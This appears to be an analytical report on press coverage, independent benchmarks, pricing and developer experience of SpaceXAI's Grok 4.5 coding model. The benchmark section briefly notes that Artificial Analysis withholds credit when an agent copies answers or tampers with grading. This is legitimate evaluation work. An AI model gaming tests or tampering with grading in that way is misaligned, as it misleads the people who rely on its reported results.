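Several outlets wrongly reported that SpaceX had already acquired Cursor. It had agreed to the purchase but not completed it. Axios called Grok 4.5 SpaceXAI's first release since going public and acquiring Cursor, and the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.5 on same day OpenAI rolls out new model* used almost the same words. PYMNTS and The Decoder also wrote that SpaceX had acquired the company, and iPhone in Canada's *SpaceXAI's New Grok 4.5 Slashes AI Coding Costs by 75 Percent* (2026) said that SpaceX owned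 it "now". Constellation Research referred to SpaceXAI's "Cursor unit" but then correctly reported that the deal should close in the third quarter.

Singh, Quartz and The Information described Cursor's status correctly, with The Information calling it a "soon-to-be subsidiary". That status has some bearing on how to read Cursor's claims. Engadget's readers could have thought Cursor was a partner whose future was undecided, when its owners were already expecting $60 billion in SpaceX shares.

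Several outlets also confused release dates. The Washington Examiner's "same day" is wrong if the new ChatGPT model it meant was GPT-5.6, which went on wide release on Thursday 9 July, a day after Grok. It is defensible if the newspaper meant GPT-Live, a family of voice models that OpenAI announced on Wednesday. SiliconANGLE mentioned GPT-Live separately, but reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol that day for a limited group of customers, and did not mention the wide release due the next day. The Next Web wrote that Grok was already available but also that "a wider public release" was due on Thursday, perhaps because an earlier post by Musk had promised it for "tomorrow".

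Decrypt compared Grok with "last year's Claude Opus", which made it sound more dated than it was. The latest Opus at the end of 2025 was Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in late November. SpaceXAI's chart used Opus 4.8, and Musk's narrower claim was about Opus 4.7, both later models.

Because no delay had been reported, Dellinger guessed that Grok "must have just skated right through" the government scrutiny that had held up GPT-5.6. Singh, Axios and Quartz mentioned the pressure on OpenAI, but none said whether officials had examined Grok. Europe was not due to get the model until mid-July, which Techzine took as a sign that SpaceXAI was cooperating with regulators to some degree.

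The outlets made fewer mistakes about prices, though their headlines were often too broad. SiliconANGLE and The Next Web both said that Grok undercut OpenAI, then listed Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. SiliconANGLE also said that Grok did the work at about half the cost because it was twice as efficient with tokens. But halving the tokens would halve the cost only if the price per token were the same, and Grok's was much lower than that of the models SpaceXAI had compared it with. Techzine gave Fable 5's output price as $25 per million tokens, half the real figure, but it did report that Grok's $6 rate applied only below 200,000 input tokens, a limit that Singh, Axios and The Decoder left out.

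iPhone in Canada's 75 per cent saving was really the difference in output price between Grok and Opus 4.8. The article justified this by saying that output usually accounts for most of the cost. Yet output made up less than a tenth of the CursorBench cost that the article also quoted, and on the mixed job priced earlier the saving was 65 per cent.

### The Decoder's argument about price

The Decoder made the most developed case for Grok 4.5 without playing down its weaknesses. It gave only the version 1.1 results for DeepSWE, where Grok did worst, trailing GPT-5.5 by 14 points and Fable 5 by 17. It also reported Grok's lower prices and SpaceXAI's claim that the model needed far fewer tokens than Opus 4.8. It argued that if both held up in practice, Grok was by far the cheapest model at its level, and the gaps on benchmarks might not matter much. The Decoder compared this to the strategy of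 Chinese companies such as Zhipu and DeepSeek, which get close to the best models and then compete on price.

The article was dated June instead of July, and it said Grok beat Opus 4.8 on SWE Bench Pro "in some configurations" although its own table showed Grok losing by 4.5 points. It also gave a single price for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which left out Luna. None of these errors weakens the central argument, which depends mostly on what happens when a cheap model fails.

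Suppose each attempt at a task costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure takes programmer time worth *h*. If the programmer notices every failure and retries with the same odds until the task succeeds, a finished task costs on average (*c* + (1 − *p*)*h*) / *p*.

The job priced earlier cost $2.60 with Grok and $15.00 with Fable 5. If their DeepSWE 1.1 scores are taken as their chances of success, and the programmer's time is ignored, a finished task costs an average of $4.91 with Grok and $21.43 with Fable. Grok stops being cheaper than Fable once each failure costs about $36, which is about 22 minutes of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. Grok loses its advantage over GPT-5.5 at about $18 per failure, or 11 minutes.

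On Terminal Bench, where Grok scored only a point below Fable, a failure would have to cost about $1,000 for Fable to be the better buy. The Decoder's claim is therefore strong for work in which Grok fails about as often as its rivals, but much weaker for the harder repairs that DeepSWE is meant to represent. The calculation assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens. It also treats a benchmark score as the chance of success on a company's own code, which overstates every model's chances.

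The next day, The Decoder added Artificial Analysis results that helped Grok's case. On the coding index where Grok came within a point of Fable 5, a task cost $2.49 with Grok, $5.07 with GPT-5.5 and $11.80 with Fable. These figures account for the tokens each model actually used, so they resolve one of The Decoder's doubts about SpaceXAI's claims. They don't include the time people spend dealing with failures.

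PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) based the opposing argument on that omission. It called the price war "a trap", because a cheaper model that fails more often can cost more per completed task once a company counts its employees' time. By its estimate, the cheapest model finished a representative business task for about $5.83, while a better one could do it to the same standard for $2.56. Grok 4.5 was not the cheapest model, so the $5.83 figure is not an estimate for it. The reasoning still applies to Grok, and the sums above show that even a little wasted time is enough to matter.

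Customers' behaviour over the summer partly supports each side. Tunguz, in *Model Release Exhaustion*, cited data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, to argue that buyers respond to price. A month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for only 6 per cent of customers' Anthropic tokens and 11 per cent of their Anthropic spending. Sol accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's tokens. Still, Fable brought in roughly three-quarters as much revenue as Sol in July despite its much higher price, so some customers evidently thought it was worth paying for.

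Going by Tunguz's numbers, The Decoder also seems to have defined the competition too narrowly. Customers who wanted to spend less could choose a cheaper model from Anthropic or OpenAI instead of Grok. On OpenRouter, six models handled 80 per cent of the traffic in the week of 10 August, at an average price of $0.50 per million tokens. For the same mix of input and output, Fable 5 cost $20 and Grok 4.5 cost $3 at its list price, six times the $0.50 average.

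## How French, Chinese and Spanish-language outlets reported it

The French technology site Clubic published *xAi n'est pas mort* (2026) at 2.32 pm Paris time on 8 July, several hours before SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5. The full headline translates as "xAI is not dead: Elon Musk and Cursor will soon unveil a new model 'at the level of Claude Opus'". Naïm Bada wrote the article in response to a post in which Musk promised the model for "tomorrow". Bada expected it on Thursday, a day later than it came, probably because it was already Wednesday in Paris when Musk wrote the post.

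Bada wrote that observers had been writing off Musk's AI ambitions after months of turmoil at xAI. The announcement was a fair answer to them, because it showed that the company was still about to release a model. But it gave no reliable evidence of how good the model was. The comparison with Claude came from Musk, and Clubic kept it in quotation marks. Bada thought the real question "isn't technical" but concerns what Cursor would lose by giving up its neutrality. He correctly reported that the purchase of Cursor should close in the third quarter, which several American outlets got wrong later that day. However, he named the buyer as SpaceXAI instead of SpaceX.

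Two days earlier, Gizmodo had run the headline "xAI Is Dead. Long Live SpaceXAI". Pearl was only joking about the company's new name, using the traditional proclamation of a new king, so his headline did not conflict with Clubic's, which contradicted the sceptics of the spring. He made fun of the animated logo and noted that xAI had reportedly spent $6.4 billion in 2025, twice its revenue. He also called the AI division critical to Musk's story about SpaceX's future, which is a reason to expect SpaceX to keep paying for it.

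Clubic was optimistic but still had doubts when SpaceXAI released its next model in August. In *Grok 4.6 s'invite à la table d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic* ("Grok 4.6 invites itself to OpenAI and Anthropic's table"), Bada (2026) asked whether it was a bluff or a return to favour.

### French reports and their American sources

On 9 July Le Monde Informatique, a trade publication for IT professionals, ran *xAI lance Grok 4.5 pour défier OpenAI et Anthropic* ("xAI launches Grok 4.5 to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic"). Louise Costa's article was largely about cost. She wrote that AI companies now competed on cost as much as on performance, and that xAI meant to stand out on cost. As evidence she cited the same Artificial Analysis figures for the cost of a coding task that The Decoder used. Unlike most launch-day reports, her article therefore included a measurement that SpaceXAI had not supplied.

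Costa made one mistake that worked against Grok. She wrote that Anthropic's most advanced models cost up to $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but those were the prices of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost twice as much.

She also quoted Anand Joshi, managing director of the market research firm JP Data, who thought it was "too early to say" whether Grok 4.5 changed the game. He found the benchmarks impressive and expected businesses to like the low token use, but left it to developers to judge the model. Le Monde Informatique probably translated the quotation from an English article. Costa writes "tokens" in her own sentences, but the quotation uses "jetons", and it translates "benchmarks" as "repères" (landmarks), a word few French speakers in the industry would use.

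Developpez, a French site for programmers, borrowed more. *SpaceXAI lance Grok 4.5, qu'Elon Musk qualifie de modèle de classe Opus* ("SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, which Elon Musk calls an Opus-class model") opens almost exactly like a Ukrainian article by Syzov (2026), *SpaceXAI випускає Grok 4.5, що Ілон описує як «модель класу Opus»*, whose headline means nearly the same thing. Syzov's text appears to be a translation of a TechCrunch report and uses its images, so French and Ukrainian readers were probably getting the same American reporter's account. That account was careful, including Musk's later and narrower comparison with Opus 4.7 and calling the price competitive only if Grok's abilities matched SpaceXAI's rhetoric.

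Developpez says in the second sentence of its headline that people will judge the model on whether it improves the quality of AI-written code. This is a stricter standard than the share of tasks solved, the measure in SpaceXAI's chart, because a program can pass its tests and still be hard to read or change.

Begeek's *Grok 4.5 arrive chez SpaceXAI, premier modèle entraîné avec Cursor* (2026) ("Grok 4.5 arrives at SpaceXAI, first model trained with Cursor") seems to follow Engadget. Both articles describe the solar system that Grok built from one prompt, and both compare its price only with Sol's and Luna's. On 10 July Begeek also repeated Engadget's error that SpaceXAI had yet to decide whether to buy Cursor. Jordan Servan, who wrote the Begeek article, added his own view that the important step was making Grok 4.5 the default model in Grok Build, because people who code would get it at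 once. He called the solar system the kind of demonstration "we see quite a lot of".

### The first Chinese notices

Chinese business news services reported the release quickly. The portal Sina carried NetEase's *SpaceX发力大模型竞争！* (2026) ("SpaceX steps up its effort in the large-model race!") at 3.37 am Beijing time on 9 July (3.37 pm on 8 July in New York), about an hour before Gizmodo published Dellinger's assessment.

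NetEase presented the model as Musk's latest attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its article made the same points that The Next Web had credited to Bloomberg, so it is probably another version of that report. NetEase added that Cursor had promised to block malicious users while protecting legitimate security work, such as finding and patching vulnerabilities. It wrongly dated the Cursor purchase to the eve of SpaceX's flotation, but SpaceX announced the purchase a few days after the flotation.

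The financial news service Yicai followed at 7.05 am with a notice by Fan (2026), *SpaceX联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5* ("SpaceX joins with Cursor to release Grok 4.5"). Fan spent much of it on OpenAI, explaining that the US government had asked the company to hold back GPT-5.6 because its misuse could threaten national security. TMTPost's *SpaceXAI联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5，面向编程与智能体任务* ("SpaceXAI joins with Cursor to release Grok 4.5, aimed at coding and agent tasks") appeared 74 minutes later and gave that reason in the same words, so either TMTPost copied Yicai or both copied someone else.

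TMTPost also reported that Grok had beaten Opus 4.8 across the board on key benchmarks, but SpaceXAI's own chart shows Opus 4.8 ahead on SWE Bench Pro and DeepSWE 1.1. Axios had written, more accurately, that the chart showed Grok ahead on "several key benchmarks". TMTPost stated as fact the companies' claims that Grok was twice as efficient with tokens as its competitors and took half as many steps. In Taiwan, TechNews put the token claim in its headline, *SpaceXAI 發表 Grok 4.5 新模型，token 效率達同級模型二倍* (2026), which translates as "SpaceXAI releases new Grok 4.5 model, with twice the token efficiency of models in its class".

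### NetEase and the price war in AI coding

NetEase published a much longer article the next day. In *“90%能力，10%成本”，Grok 4.5 “白菜价”！ 马斯克开打AI编程价格战*, Xiaoxiao (2026) argued that while OpenAI and Anthropic competed to build the most capable model, Musk was offering something close to it for much less. The headline means "'90% of the ability, 10% of the cost': Grok 4.5 at 'cabbage prices'! Musk starts a price war in AI coding", where "cabbage prices" is a Chinese expression for very cheap.

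Xiaoxiao ran no test for this argument. The numbers came from the two companies and from outside testers.

| What Xiaoxiao reported | Who produced it | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| 62% on DeepSWE 1.0, 83.3% on Terminal Bench 2.1, 64.7% on SWE Bench Pro | SpaceXAI | Grok scored 53% on DeepSWE 1.1 |
| 15,954 output tokens per task, against 67,020 for Opus 4.8 | SpaceXAI | Opus ran at its maximum setting |
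| 66.7% on CursorBench for $1.51 a task, against 70.5% and $17.32 for Fable 5 | Cursor | Grok's training data included a copy of Cursor's codebase |
| Fourth place, at $0.49 a task | Artificial Analysis | The tasks were general office work |
| A lava lamp far worse than the one Opus 4.7 made | BridgeMind, an AI testing platform | One exercise in interface design |

The slogan in the headline best fits the CursorBench figures, where Grok reached 95 per cent of Fable 5's score at 9 per cent of the cost. But Cursor had left that benchmark out of its launch results because of contamination. Alongside the score, Xiaoxiao gave only a general caution that tests differ in their tasks and in the limits of their training data. On the Artificial Analysis test of coding agents, Grok came even closer to Fable's score but cost 21 per cent as much. The slogan therefore overstates the discount, but the argument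 still holds because a saving of about four-fifths is very large.

Artificial Analysis said the $0.49 figure was nearly 90 per cent less than the cost of the models ranked above Grok. That also fits the headline, but the test did not measure coding. The $0.49 is not comparable with Cursor's $1.51 either, because the two firms set different tasks.

Xiaoxiao quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who thought the data gave Grok a "Pareto advantage" in coding, and explained the term as being ahead on both performance and cost. By that definition, Grok had an advantage on CursorBench over Opus 4.8, which scored lower and cost more, but not over Fable 5, which scored higher and cost more. The figures support a weaker claim, that a customer had to pay more than Grok's price to get a better score. Economists call this being on the Pareto frontier, and Fable 5 was also on it.

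The article's practical evidence came from two enthusiastic users. Danny Limanseta, a product designer with early access, had used Grok to build part of a computer game, and Arnab Ghosh, a computer vision researcher, had used it to revive a seven-year-old research project. Xiaoxiao also reported Musk's prediction that Grok could run at least twice as fast once SpaceXAI moved it to its own inference software, written for Nvidia's GB300 chips.

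BridgeMind also supplied the idea of a price war, remarking that the war over intelligence had just become a war over price. A price war requires competitors to respond, and by 10 July none had. OpenAI later cut the prices of Luna and Sol, which makes Xiaoxiao's headline look more accurate, though the company may have had other reasons for the cuts. The claim that Musk started the war is harder to support, because when OpenAI widely released Luna on 9 July, it was already cheaper per token than Grok.

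Xiaoxiao, like Bada, saw a comeback. Under the heading "Back at the card table", the article recounted Grok's scandals and the loss of all eleven co-founders, and noted that many people had dismissed SpaceXAI as a competitor a year earlier. Axios took up the same theme about a month later, with a stronger model to base it on.

### The delay in the European Union

Axios mentioned in half a sentence that Grok 4.5 was not yet available in the EU, but European outlets gave this more weight. Servan called it a pebble in the shoe and wrote that in 2026 such a thing "stings". The German trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) considered it the most important part of the news for its readers and blamed the EU AI Act's obligations for particularly capable models. It told teams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to wait, although Switzerland is outside the EU and SpaceXAI's notice applied only to member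 states.

SpaceXAI's launch post gave no reason for the delay, but Cursor's staff cited "notification requirements under the EU AI Act" in the forum thread *Grok 4.5 Not showing in Models on 3.10.20*. They did not explain what the companies had to report, or to whom. In *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, one European customer asked how other AI companies avoided such delays. Cursor's replies in the thread never really answered this. They said that the company had to meet a regulatory requirement and that the EU was still in the process of accepting the model.

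The block covered every SpaceXAI product, the company's API and Cursor, and it depended on where the user was. A Californian travelling in Europe found that Grok had disappeared from the list of models. A writer in Paris or Berlin therefore could not ordinarily try the model in launch week and had to rely on the companies' claims, published benchmarks and other people's trials. One user in the EU reported testing Grok through a VPN, which makes a computer appear to be in another country, and Cursor's staff said they would not generally ban anyone for using one.

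The delay probably does not explain the lack of testing in the European reports. None of the ten English-language reports compared earlier described a trial by its author either, though most of those authors could have tried the model on the day. The delay probably had more effect afterwards, when programmers elsewhere were posting their first impressions and using Grok at a discount. A subscriber to Cursor's most expensive individual plan complained of being shut out "during the exact week its price is discounted".

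SpaceXAI had promised access in the EU by mid-July, and Cursor had promised it "in the coming weeks". EU users were still without it when a user with a version of Cursor built on 12 July reported the model missing, in *Grok 4.5 not showing in agents dropdown or model settings*. By 26 July, Cursor had added to its announcement that Grok 4.5 was "now available everywhere", without dating the change. Access therefore opened between 12 and 26 July, at most 18 days after the launch. Cursor had offered its double allowance for the first week and then extended it to 21 July, so European subscribers got little more than a week of it at best and may have missed it entirely.

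The customer who asked about other companies had also calculated that, if Musk kept his promise of a new Grok every month, a delay would mean missing half a version or a whole one. SpaceXAI had announced Grok 4.6 by 13 August, about five weeks after Grok 4.5, so EU users missed at most about half of the time when Grok 4.5 was the company's newest model.

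## What independent benchmarks found

Artificial Analysis published results for Grok 4.5 on launch day, and other testers followed. Their results largely confirmed that the model was cheap and used few tokens for coding. The results supported the comparison with Opus 4.8 more strongly in coding than in office work, and gave only limited support to the claim that Grok was fast.

### The Intelligence Index

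Artificial Analysis combines ten scores from nine tests into its Intelligence Index. In June it reweighted the index so that agent tasks make up half of the total (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GDPval-AA, which covers professional office work, counts for 20 per cent, Terminal-Bench for 16, and τ³-Banking, a simulation of customer service at a bank, for 14. The other half comes from difficult academic questions, scientific programming, long documents and factual recall.

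Grok 4.5 placed fourth on Artificial Analysis' index with a score of 54, behind Fable 5 (60), Opus 4.8 (56) and GPT-5.5 (55) (*SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth*, 2026). The closest model below it from another company was GLM 5.2, with 51, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46. Grok 4.3 had scored 38 on the same version of the index, 16 points lower than Grok 4.5. Musk said the new model was three times as large as Grok 4.3. It could take in only half as much text at once, 500,000 tokens instead of 1 million.

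Grok 4.5 held fourth place for a day or two. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 59, and Terra, the middle version of GPT-5.6, scored 55. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 57 on 16 July. When Artificial Analysis published *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six models ranked above Grok.

Small gaps on this index mean little. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade the answers, which raised scores slightly. The five-point improvement it reported for Grok 4.6 a week later suggests that Grok 4.5's score rose from 54 to 56 without any change to the model.

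### Coding agents and the cost of a task

Grok in Grok Build had tied with GPT-5.5 in Codex on the firm's Coding Agent Index. At launch, the index averaged scores from DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas QnA, in which an agent answers questions about how a codebase works.

Grok's score had fallen from 76 to 64 by August because the index had changed, not because the model had got worse. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that an answer on SWE-Atlas now had to meet every criterion to earn any credit, and that the index used a different version of Terminal-Bench. Two of the firm's Japanese-language pages, *Claude CodeとGrok Build* and *CodexとGrok Build*, give the August results at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

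| Model and effort | Index | DeepSWE | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Tokens (Grok = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, max | 67 | 66% | $11.69 | 23.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 65 | 69% | $6.42 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 64 | 65% | $3.85 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.5, high | 64 | 60% | $2.44 | 15.5 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, max | 62 | 56% | $7.72 | 23.1 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 61 | 64% | $4.75 | 10.2 | 3.4 |
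| Opus 4.8, medium | 56 | 49% | $3.30 | 12.0 | 2.2 |

The last column gives ratios because Artificial Analysis changed how it counted tokens for some agents. Between July and August, the raw counts for Grok, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 roughly doubled, while their costs hardly changed and the ratios stayed nearly the same.

The firm calculates the cost of a task by multiplying the number of new input, cached input and output tokens by their respective prices. It averages the costs across the attempts at each task, then across the tasks in each benchmark, and finally across the three benchmarks. The result can differ greatly from what the price list suggests. In July, Grok used 1.9 million tokens per coding task and GPT-5.5 used 6.2 million, and Grok's input price was 40 per cent of GPT-5.5's. Grok cost about half as much per task, $2.49 against $5.07, although multiplying those two ratios would predict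 one-eighth. GPT-5.5 presumably used many of its extra tokens to reread cached text, which is cheap.

The cost also depends on the tasks. The software engineer Osmani, in *Notes on Grok 4.5*, wrote that Grok tied with GPT-5.5 on the coding index at roughly $0.31 per task. But $0.31 was the cost of a task on the Intelligence Index, and a coding task cost eight times as much. (The launch-day post also gives the coding figure once as $2.59.)

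Grok was clearly cheaper than its nearest rivals on both indexes. On the Intelligence Index, GPT-5.5 cost $0.99 per task and Opus 4.8 cost $1.78. On the coding index, Opus 4.8 was cheaper than Grok only at its lowest effort setting, where it cost $2.18 and scored 49. Some models with somewhat weaker results cost even less than Grok. Luna scored 51 on the Intelligence Index at $0.21 per task, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04.

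SpaceXAI's claim that Grok uses half as many tokens also held up for coding. Even at medium effort, Opus 4.8 used more than twice as many tokens as Grok and scored eight points lower. Sol at high effort matched Grok's score but also used more than twice as many tokens. The claim that Grok needed under half as many steps has weaker support. Grok averaged 61 turns per task on the coding index, slightly more than half the 112 that Sol averaged at maximum effort.

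### Speed

SpaceXAI advertised 80 tokens a second under the heading "Faster than flash models", flash being a common name for small, quick models. Artificial Analysis later measured lower speeds. Its *Grok 4.5 (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* recorded 67 tokens a second in October, and its *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* recorded 52, compared with 60 for Claude Sonnet 5. These results don't rule out 80 in July, when the service was new. Osmani cited about 110 from an informal contest between models.

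Artificial Analysis found that Grok took 11 seconds to produce its first token, while Sol took 92. Sol then wrote faster, at 102 tokens per second to Grok's 60, but Grok still finished a 500-token reply in 19 seconds, compared with 97 for Sol.

That advantage disappeared on long coding jobs. Grok took 15.5 minutes per task, one and a half times as long as GPT-5.5, while Sol at high effort reached the same score in 6.2 minutes. These times include running commands as well as writing text, so a model that writes little can still be slow. Musk had claimed only that Grok was faster than an Opus-class model. Grok was more than seven minutes faster than Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, but slower than Opus at medium effort.

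### DeepSWE and the choice of harness

DeepSWE is designed so that its tasks are unlikely to overlap with models' training data. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages and never submitted the solutions to those projects. A hand-written program for each task checks how the finished software behaves, so different implementations can pass. Models attempt the full set four times without internet access.

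*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* also reported that solutions to the tasks need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Most projects supply only one task, so knowing a few codebases well helps little. SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, takes a much larger set of tasks from roughly 40 projects, according to a conference summary by AI Engineer.

SpaceXAI's launch chart gave Grok 62 per cent in its own harness, and that score looks sound. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.0* attributes the run to Artificial Analysis, whose August scores for Grok, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are all within about two points of those on the chart.

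Osmani called the neutral-harness results "a little softer", which understates the nine-point drop in Datacurve's common harness. Both versions of DeepSWE contain the same 113 tasks, but Datacurve also changed the agents' environments and how it checks their finished code, which may account for part of the drop.

A common harness isn't necessarily neutral either. Datacurve used mini-swe-agent, which works mainly through a command line, and a model that learned to work with richer tools may do worse in it. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 solved 54.7 per cent of tasks in Codex and 50.5 per cent in a bare terminal harness, while its smallest version solved 52.1 and 37.4 per cent. Grok's nine-point loss on DeepSWE is between those two drops, but its main rivals lost nothing in the common harness.

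Grok reportedly did well on some tasks outside its own software. GitHub (2026) added the model to its Copilot coding tools on 28 July and reported strong results on terminal tasks, particularly when Grok could run several tools in parallel. GitHub gave no numbers, and it was announcing a model it had just begun to sell.

The six-point gap between Grok and Opus 4.8 in the common harness is about seven tasks out of 113. With so few tasks, the margin of error on either score could be as much as nine points each way, so the order of the two is uncertain. Fable 5 led Grok by 17 points, or about 19 tasks, which is much harder to explain by chance.

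Terminal-Bench is more exposed to training-data overlap because its tasks and solutions are public. From August, Artificial Analysis gave no credit when it caught an agent copying the answer or tampering with the grading. Grok still scored 84 per cent in Grok Build, close to the 83.3 per cent that SpaceXAI had published, but this check can't catch solutions that a model memorised during training. By then the test was also too easy to separate the best models, with Grok, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 within about a point of one another. A later version has 66 harder tasks, and Grok 4.5 solved 10.6 per cent of them, according to Artificial Analysis.

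### Wrong answers and office work

Grok 4.5 answered more factual questions correctly than Grok 4.3 but was also more likely to guess. On AA-Omniscience, the factual recall test in the Intelligence Index, its accuracy rose from 35 to 52 per cent and its hallucination rate from 25 to 54 per cent. Handy AI listed the higher hallucination rate among the model's weaknesses. That rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Out of every 100 questions on the test, Grok 4.5 got about 26 wrong, compared with 16 for Grok 4.3.

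That is still a step backwards for anyone using the model for research or legal work, where no test suite will catch a false statement. It barely affected the headline score of 54 because the index gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding false answers, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and evaluate AI models, tested Grok on coding and office work. On APEX-SWE, which includes building and debugging software, Grok solved 51.2 per cent of tasks, with a margin of error of six points, according to Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX*. Only Fable 5 did better. Grok had the highest score on the integration tasks, at 65 per cent, and ranked third on observability, at 37.3 per cent.

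Grok 4.5 did much worse on APEX-Agents, a set of 480 long assignments in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. It completed 34.2 per cent of them and came seventh. Corporate law was its weakest field. It completed 25.4 per cent of those assignments, and scored 52.2 per cent when Mercor gave credit for partly finished work. Sol scored 60.2 per cent in law on what appears to be the same partial-credit measure, and Mercor put Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 level with Sol. Harvey's legal benchmark, on which SpaceXAI had briefly claimed first place, is a different test, but Mercor's results do not suggest that Grok led in legal work.

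Grok's advantage in token use also largely disappeared on these assignments. Mercor divides each model's score by the tokens it used, and Grok scored 31.5 points per million tokens, compared with 30.2 for Opus 4.8 and 33.1 for GPT-5.5. These figures imply that Grok used about 1.09 million tokens per attempt, only 6 per cent fewer than GPT-5.5, which used about 1.16 million. Sol used 757,000. Mercor labels its Grok run "xHigh", a setting that GitHub does not list for the model, so the effort level may not match the one Artificial Analysis used.

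### The comparison with Opus 4.8

Musk's phrase "Opus-class" was fair for coding. Grok in Grok Build scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and 12 points higher than Opus 4.7, the model Musk later specified. Customers who planned to use Grok in another harness had less reason to expect similar results.

Opus 4.8 was better at most of the office work that these firms tested. On GDPval-AA, where AI judges compare models' work, it was rated 1600 and Grok 1543. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means the judges would prefer Opus about 58 per cent of the time. In Mercor's investment banking tasks, which gave credit for partial work, Opus scored 50.6 per cent and Grok 44.2. Handy AI noted that Grok led both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on AutomationBench-AA, a simulation of routine business operations. Grok also came top on τ³-Banking, though it solved only 33 per cent of the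 customer service tasks.

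## What developers found when they used it

Programmers who tried Grok 4.5 in July mostly gave it work they already had, so their results were realistic but hard to compare. Most who liked it described it as fast, cheap and the first Grok they would seriously consider for coding. However, people who examined its work more closely tended to find more faults.

On launch day, the people with the most experience of the model worked for Musk or for Cursor, so they had little reason to publicise a bad result. Cursor's staff, including chief executive Michael Truell, had helped to build the model and were about to join SpaceX.

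Outsiders had no such stake, but many of them were using Grok for free or with Cursor's doubled first-week allowance, so early remarks about how cheap it felt are weaker evidence than the measured costs.

### Jobs described on Hacker News

Many of the first outside reports appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The launch thread had 1,454 comments when Osmani linked to it, and a large share were about Musk, Google or the economics of AI. A few described a specific piece of work.

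A user called paradox460 regularly tested new models by asking them to remove Tailwind, a popular styling toolkit, from a web application several years old, which meant changing the build system, the stylesheets and most of the components. Opus 4.6 could barely do it and Sonnet 4 could not, but Grok "aced it, rather quickly and cheaply, surprisingly". The user ran every model in Oh My Pi, a harness that neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor makes, so Grok's success did not depend on the companies' own software. Handy AI repeated the story but said only that Opus had been struggling, without mentioning that the version tested was two versions older than Opus 4.8.

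Another user, jonathaneunice, asked Grok in Cursor to review a set of tests that too often checked a program's internal state instead of its results. Grok explained the gaps, recommended a well-known testing library and divided the work into stages. After one round of feedback, it wrote much better tests within minutes. In a broader review of the code, it found and fixed an embarrassing, long-standing bug. The user had previously trusted only GPT or Opus with that kind of task. Handy AI added that "previous approaches" had missed the bug, but the original comment mentions no earlier search for it.

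Another user had Grok investigate a fault that had caused an incident in a live project. Grok found the cause, changed the configuration, deployed the fix and checked it, all in under 30 minutes. The day before, the user had spent more than three hours on the problem with Claude Sonnet 5 without making progress. The conditions favoured Grok, because it ran at high effort while Sonnet ran at medium, and because the user had had a day to learn about the fault before trying Grok.

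The most negative report came from a programmer who gave Grok a much easier job, folding some helper functions into the code that used them. The change should have taken about ten lines, but Grok rewrote half of the modules involved. The programmer called the model "borderline unusable" because it kept failing at basic requests. Two other users who had tried both Grok and GLM 5.2 preferred GLM, though one of them was in the EU and could reach Grok only through a VPN.

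Outside coding, the user rayiner also reported favourably on Grok, finding it comparable to Opus in quality on legal work but much faster. The standard was modest, as rayiner likened the output to a law student intern's and valued it as a start on a blank page. This is compatible with Mercor's finding that corporate law was Grok's weakest field, because a model can write a useful rough draft even if it can't complete the whole assignment.

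### How much the anecdotes can show

Each success shows that Grok could do a certain job at least once, which is useful to someone with a similar job, but it gives very little evidence about whether Grok was better than another model. On Artificial Analysis' August run of DeepSWE, Grok solved 60 per cent of the tasks and Fable 5 solved 66. If a programmer gives each model one attempt at a task of that difficulty, and their chances of success are independent, Grok alone will succeed about 20 per cent of the time and Fable alone about 26 per cent. Grok will therefore win more than two in five of the trials in which only one model succeeds. Even if developers report their results honestly, plenty of them will describe Grok beating a model that is better on average.

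The people who posted were also not a random sample. Those who tried Grok briefly and went back to Claude had little reason to write about it, while those who had unexpected success with it had more. Several people who posted favourable reports said they were surprised, and jonathaneunice admitted to having had little confidence in Grok beforehand. Earlier versions had left expectations so low that users could praise Grok 4.5 for work they would not have mentioned if Opus had done it.

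Within two hours of the Hacker News thread opening, the user redox99 called Grok very fast and very well priced, and placed it at the lower end of the Opus tier alongside GLM 5.2. But redox99 said it would take "quite a while" to get a feel for how smart it was. Developers can easily notice speed and price in a first session, but judgment is much harder to assess because a bad design decision may not cause trouble for weeks.

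### Osmani's assessment

Osmani had been sceptical of earlier Grok launches and said he wanted to judge this one fairly. He called it "the most impressive Grok yet" and the first he would describe as "frontier-adjacent". His recommendation was still quite limited. He concluded that the model was useful in his own work for fast, cost-sensitive jobs where mistakes mattered less.

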